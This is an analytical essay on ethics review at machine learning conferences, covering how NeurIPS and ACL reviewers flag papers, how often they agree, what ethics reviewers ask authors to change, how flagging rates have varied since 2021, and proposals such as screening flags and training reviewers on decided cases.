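### What ethics reviewers can do

Ethics reviewers are volunteers who advise on flagged papers. NeurIPS had 105 in 2021, many from outside machine learning. NeurIPS (2026) invited people to nominate themselves for that year's conference and asked each reviewer to take up to five papers, mainly between 6 and 20 July, with an emergency period until 13 August.

NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024) treat a flag as a claim that an ethical concern exists, which the ethics reviewer should "validate or disprove". Deepfakes are one example of such a concern. The reviewer considers whether the risk is real and whether the authors have done enough about it, and may suggest mitigations or conclude that there was no concern. The authors don't have to resolve the risk completely.

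Ethics reviewers can't reject a paper. The program committee considers their reviews and may, in rare cases, reject a submission that has "grossly violated" the Code of Ethics. Leaving out a sentence about deepfakes falls far short of that standard. According to NeurIPS, when papers were rejected on these grounds, the authors received detailed guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit.

The 2021 outcomes were also mild. Bengio and colleagues report that the chairs conditionally accepted eight papers, requiring specific mitigations, and eventually accepted all eight. The chairs rejected one paper on ethical grounds because its authors could not realistically have made the required changes before the final deadline.

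Authors still have some reason to dislike a flag. NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers that year, compared with 25.6% of all submissions, and authors withdrew 29% of flagged papers, compared with 20% overall. But some reviewers flagged papers because they didn't like them, for instance when the results were badly presented, so these figures don't show that a flag hurts a paper's chances.

Most advice from ethics reviewers is also unenforced. Liu and colleagues explain that nobody checks whether authors followed it unless acceptance is conditional. Without that condition, authors can promise to add a paragraph and never write it.

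### How often two committees flag the same paper

In 2021, NeurIPS reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. More than one reviewer flagged the same paper in only eight cases, although nearly every submission had at least three reviews.

That year's program chairs also ran an experiment that lets us compare whole committees. They duplicated a random tenth of the submissions and gave each copy its own reviewers and area chair, who didn't know about the duplication (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*). Of the 882 duplicated papers still under review when the first reviews came out, one set of committees flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, with three papers flagged by both.

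When one committee flagged a paper, the other also flagged it about 13% of the time. The committees flagged three of the same papers, compared with about 0.6 expected if they had flagged papers at random, so their agreement was better than chance, though not by much. They agreed on 95.6% of all the papers, but only because both left nearly everything unflagged.

Ordinary decisions to accept or reject papers are noisy as well. The committees reached different decisions on 23% of the duplicated papers, and one committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Flagging papers looks more like choosing them for talks or spotlights, since both tasks involve picking out a few unusual papers without a clear standard. The two sets of committees recommended 29 and 25 papers for these, and again agreed on only three.

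The overlap also gives a very rough idea of how much reviewers miss. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If every paper worth flagging were equally easy to notice, and the committees made no false flags, the same method would give

$$\hat{N} = \frac{23 \times 22}{3} \approx 169$$

papers worth flagging among the 882, of which each committee found about one in eight. Some flags were mistaken, though. If a third of them were, and the three shared flags were all sound, the estimate falls to about 75 papers, and each committee found one in five. An estimate based on three papers could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. But even the lower figure suggests that reviewers leave most papers with a real concern unflagged.

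A late keyword search found papers on generating faces and voices that reviewers had failed to flag. It also found papers that used withdrawn datasets, and nobody knows how many others it failed to find.

These figures cover every kind of ethical concern, including consent, copyright and plagiarism. Reviewers marked "inappropriate potential applications and impact", the category closest to misuse, on only 52 of the 265 flagged papers. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how consistently reviewers apply the direct-path rule. A reviewer might also have noticed a missing disclosure and asked for it in the review without flagging the paper, as the table above recommends.

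### Whether ethics reviewers agree with each other

Ethics reviewers often disagreed too, although they know the subject better than ordinary reviewers, so inexperience may not be the only reason ordinary reviewers disagree. In 2021, two ethics reviewers assessed each of 202 flagged papers. The figures below are calculated from the percentages that Bengio and colleagues published.

| Question | Both said yes | Split | Both said no |
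|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paper have an ethical issue? | 39% | 26% | 35% |
| Did the authors adequately acknowledge it? | 18% | 35% | 47% |

The pairs of experts agreed 74% of the time on whether there was an issue, compared with about 50% expected by chance. They agreed only a little more often than chance on whether the authors had acknowledged it (65% against about 54%), which is the question closer to judging a disclosure.

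The form may have caused part of this. The figures imply that for at least 17% of the papers, neither ethics reviewer saw an ethical issue, yet at least one said the authors had failed to acknowledge "the issue". Some reviewers must have understood the second question differently from others.

Neither expert found an issue in 35% of the papers, so these were probably false alarms. Both experts still had to spend time on them, and they often had to read the whole paper because the authors' checklist pointers were not enough.

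If nobody comments on a missing disclosure, that is weak evidence that the paper didn't need one, and a single request for more text is weak evidence that the authors broke the rule. The rule may still be clear for a plain optimiser or a realistic face generator, but these results make it doubtful that reviewers will notice when a paper breaks it.

### What ethics reviewers ask for

Liu and colleagues read all 96 public ethics reviews from 2021, which covered 50 papers. Reviewers suggested adding material in 67% of the reviews and removing some in 6%. One of the suggested removals was an example attack. In 51% of the reviews, they asked the authors to identify or discuss an ethical issue further, and in 27% they recommended steps towards mitigation, which sometimes meant only a fuller discussion of possible defences.

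Authors responded to 56 of the 96 reviews, and every time they were willing to adopt at least some of the suggestions. This is limited evidence about authors in general, because nearly all the public reviews belong to accepted papers. The reviews of 215 rejected papers stayed private, and those authors may have been less agreeable or had papers with worse problems.

One ethics reviewer called a paper "a very 'upstream' methodological contribution" and said concerns would arise more naturally in later applied work, but still thought the paper "would have benefited from some discussion of the possible applications" and what they would mean for society. A second ethics reviewer complained that the same paper had largely ignored its negative implications. The authors disputed this but promised to expand their discussion to cover social robotics and surveillance.

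The first reviewer's stated reason for asking, that the concerns would arise in future applied work, isn't enough under the direct-path rule because it describes an indirect path to misuse. But being upstream doesn't in itself excuse a paper, since a method can have a direct path to misuse without being an application. The reviewer should have asked whether the method helped surveillance more than it helped machine learning in general. The authors' promise to discuss surveillance is some evidence that it might have, though authors facing two critical reviewers could find a surveillance use for almost any method.

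A reviewer may have more clearly asked too much of a paper on algorithms for choosing which test to run next when several explanations are possible. The paper had no impact statement, so the ethics reviewer suggested discussing broader impacts in the conclusion. The reviewer named no particular harm in the quoted remark, so the authors could have answered it with a paragraph that would fit any paper in their area.

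### Flags that should not have been raised

Language technology conferences have received many unnecessary ethics flags. *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* (Alikhani and Prabhakaran, 2024) reports that most papers flagged in ACL Rolling Review came with no justification, or with one such as "None" or "No ethical concerns". Many others were flagged because they lacked the optional section on ethical considerations or had an incomplete checklist.

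They also reject several common beliefs about which papers need an ethics review. A dataset on misinformation might have a dual use, but its topic doesn't automatically call for a full review. Work in a high-stakes field such as medicine or law doesn't automatically need one either, if the authors have followed the regulations and described their precautions. They warn that over-flagging adds to everyone's workload and might hold up valuable research.

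Alikhani and Prabhakaran recommend that a reviewer who has already identified a problem, such as a possible copyright violation, raise it with the authors in the ordinary review. The same advice suits a missing disclosure, because a reviewer who can see that a face generator helps fraudsters doesn't need an ethicist to confirm it.

Ethics review has a higher threshold than disclosure. ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* define a substantial ethical issue as an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of the field. An ordinary paper on realistic image generation may therefore need no ethics review, because its risk is normal for image generation, but it still has a misuse to disclose under the NeurIPS rule. A reviewer who confuses the two standards could flag such papers for ethics review unnecessarily or excuse them from disclosure.

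The two errors also differ in how much harm they do. If a reviewer misses a direct path, readers may never learn what the paper changed for a forger, whereas asking a generic paper for speculation only fills a few lines with a warning that readers will skip. It is therefore better to ask when a specific misuse looks plausible, as long as the reviewer will accept a good answer. Flagging a paper needs a stronger reason, because a mistaken flag can take hours of other people's time.

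### Flagging rates since 2021

Reviewers have flagged a larger share of NeurIPS papers since 2021, though the rise hasn't been steady. The 2021 row covers only the main track, while the later rows include the datasets and benchmarks track, where flags are more common.

| Year | Submissions | Flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | 4.4% |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.8% |
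| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | 5.5% |

The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from NeurIPS (2023), whose table is marked preliminary, and those for 2024 come from a NeurIPS fact sheet (2024). The 2022 organisers counted differently. In *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) report 500 flagged papers, 419 in the main track and 81 in the other. Because 115 of the main-track papers had no category marked, the organisers checked them by hand and found no apparent ethical issue in 103.

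The NeurIPS (2025) fact sheet lists 641 ethics reviewers and 21,575 submissions but not the number of flags. There seems to be no published count of flags for 2025 or 2026.

The flagging rate depends on the form, the instructions and the reviewers as well as the papers, so a change in the rate doesn't by itself show that researchers are taking ethics more or less seriously. The 2023 ethics chairs took that year's lower rate as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, but the rate rose by almost half in 2024. Changes to the form also affect the counts for individual categories. For example, the number of main-track papers flagged for "inappropriate potential applications" rose from 47 in 2022 to 76 in 2023, but reviewers had to choose at least one category in 2023, whereas in 2022 they had left 80 flagged papers without any.

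### Ways to make the judgments more consistent

Several conferences now screen flags before assigning ethics reviewers. The ethics chairs of NAACL (2021), the North American conference on language technology, received 156 flagged papers and cut them to 113, mostly by asking reviewers who hadn't explained their flags to explain or withdraw them. At the main ACL conference in 2024, reviewers flagged 391 papers, and the chairs decided that 75 needed a full ethics review, according to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024). The reported outcomes were one paper with no issue, 24 with minor issues, 27 with major issues and four recommendations to reject.

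Screening seems to remove many false alarms. Only one of 56 decisions at ACL was "no issue", while at NeurIPS in 2021 both ethics reviewers found no issues in about a third of the papers. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of screening, because an ethics chair took part in each ACL decision, and chairs had already judged that the paper needed review. Screening is also meant to be quick, and ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook* (2025) sets a target of 48 hours. However, it doesn't catch problems in papers that nobody flagged.

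Keyword searches can find some of those. Bengio and colleagues wanted future chairs to search systematically and send matching papers to ethics review automatically, and the 2022 organisers searched again for terms such as "surveillance" and "facial recognition". But a search matches a paper's topic rather than its contribution, so it would pick up an optimiser that happened to be tested on faces and miss a fine-tuning method whose paper never mentions them. Automatic flags would also repeat the mistake that Alikhani and Prabhakaran describe, of treating a sensitive topic as a reason for review. It would be better to send each match to the area chair with a question such as "Does this work make generated faces more convincing, and do the authors disclose that?"

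Software that reads the whole paper might do better than keywords, but it won't improve consistency if its scores vary from run to run, as they did with the checklist assistant that Goldberg and colleagues tested. Goldberg and colleagues didn't give reviewers access to the assistant, to avoid biasing them.

Requiring a written reason for each flag takes little effort and is probably worthwhile. Technical and ethics reviewers suggested it to the 2022 organisers, along with an FAQ and "office hours" when reviewers could ask for advice. ACL Rolling Review requires a written reason but still found that most flags came without a usable one, so the form has to reject "None" as an answer.

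Training would help most if it used cases that have already been decided. In a University of Washington course (2025), students wrote an ethics review of about 300 words on a real paper and could later compare it with the official NeurIPS reviews. Conferences could ask their reviewers to do a five-minute version of this exercise with one paper on an image generator, one on an optimiser and two that fall between them. The answers would need an agreed explanation, because a new reviewer who copied the official reviews from 2021 would also learn the disagreements among them.

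Good precedents have become harder to collect. In 2021 anyone could read the ethics reviews of accepted papers, but NeurIPS now publishes them only if the authors agree. This restriction is reasonable because it protects authors from being singled out. The chairs could still provide precedents by publishing short invented cases based on real ones, each with the disclosure they would expect and the reason for it. They could also give these cases to a few hundred reviewers and check whether their answers agree more often than reviewers' flags did in 2021.
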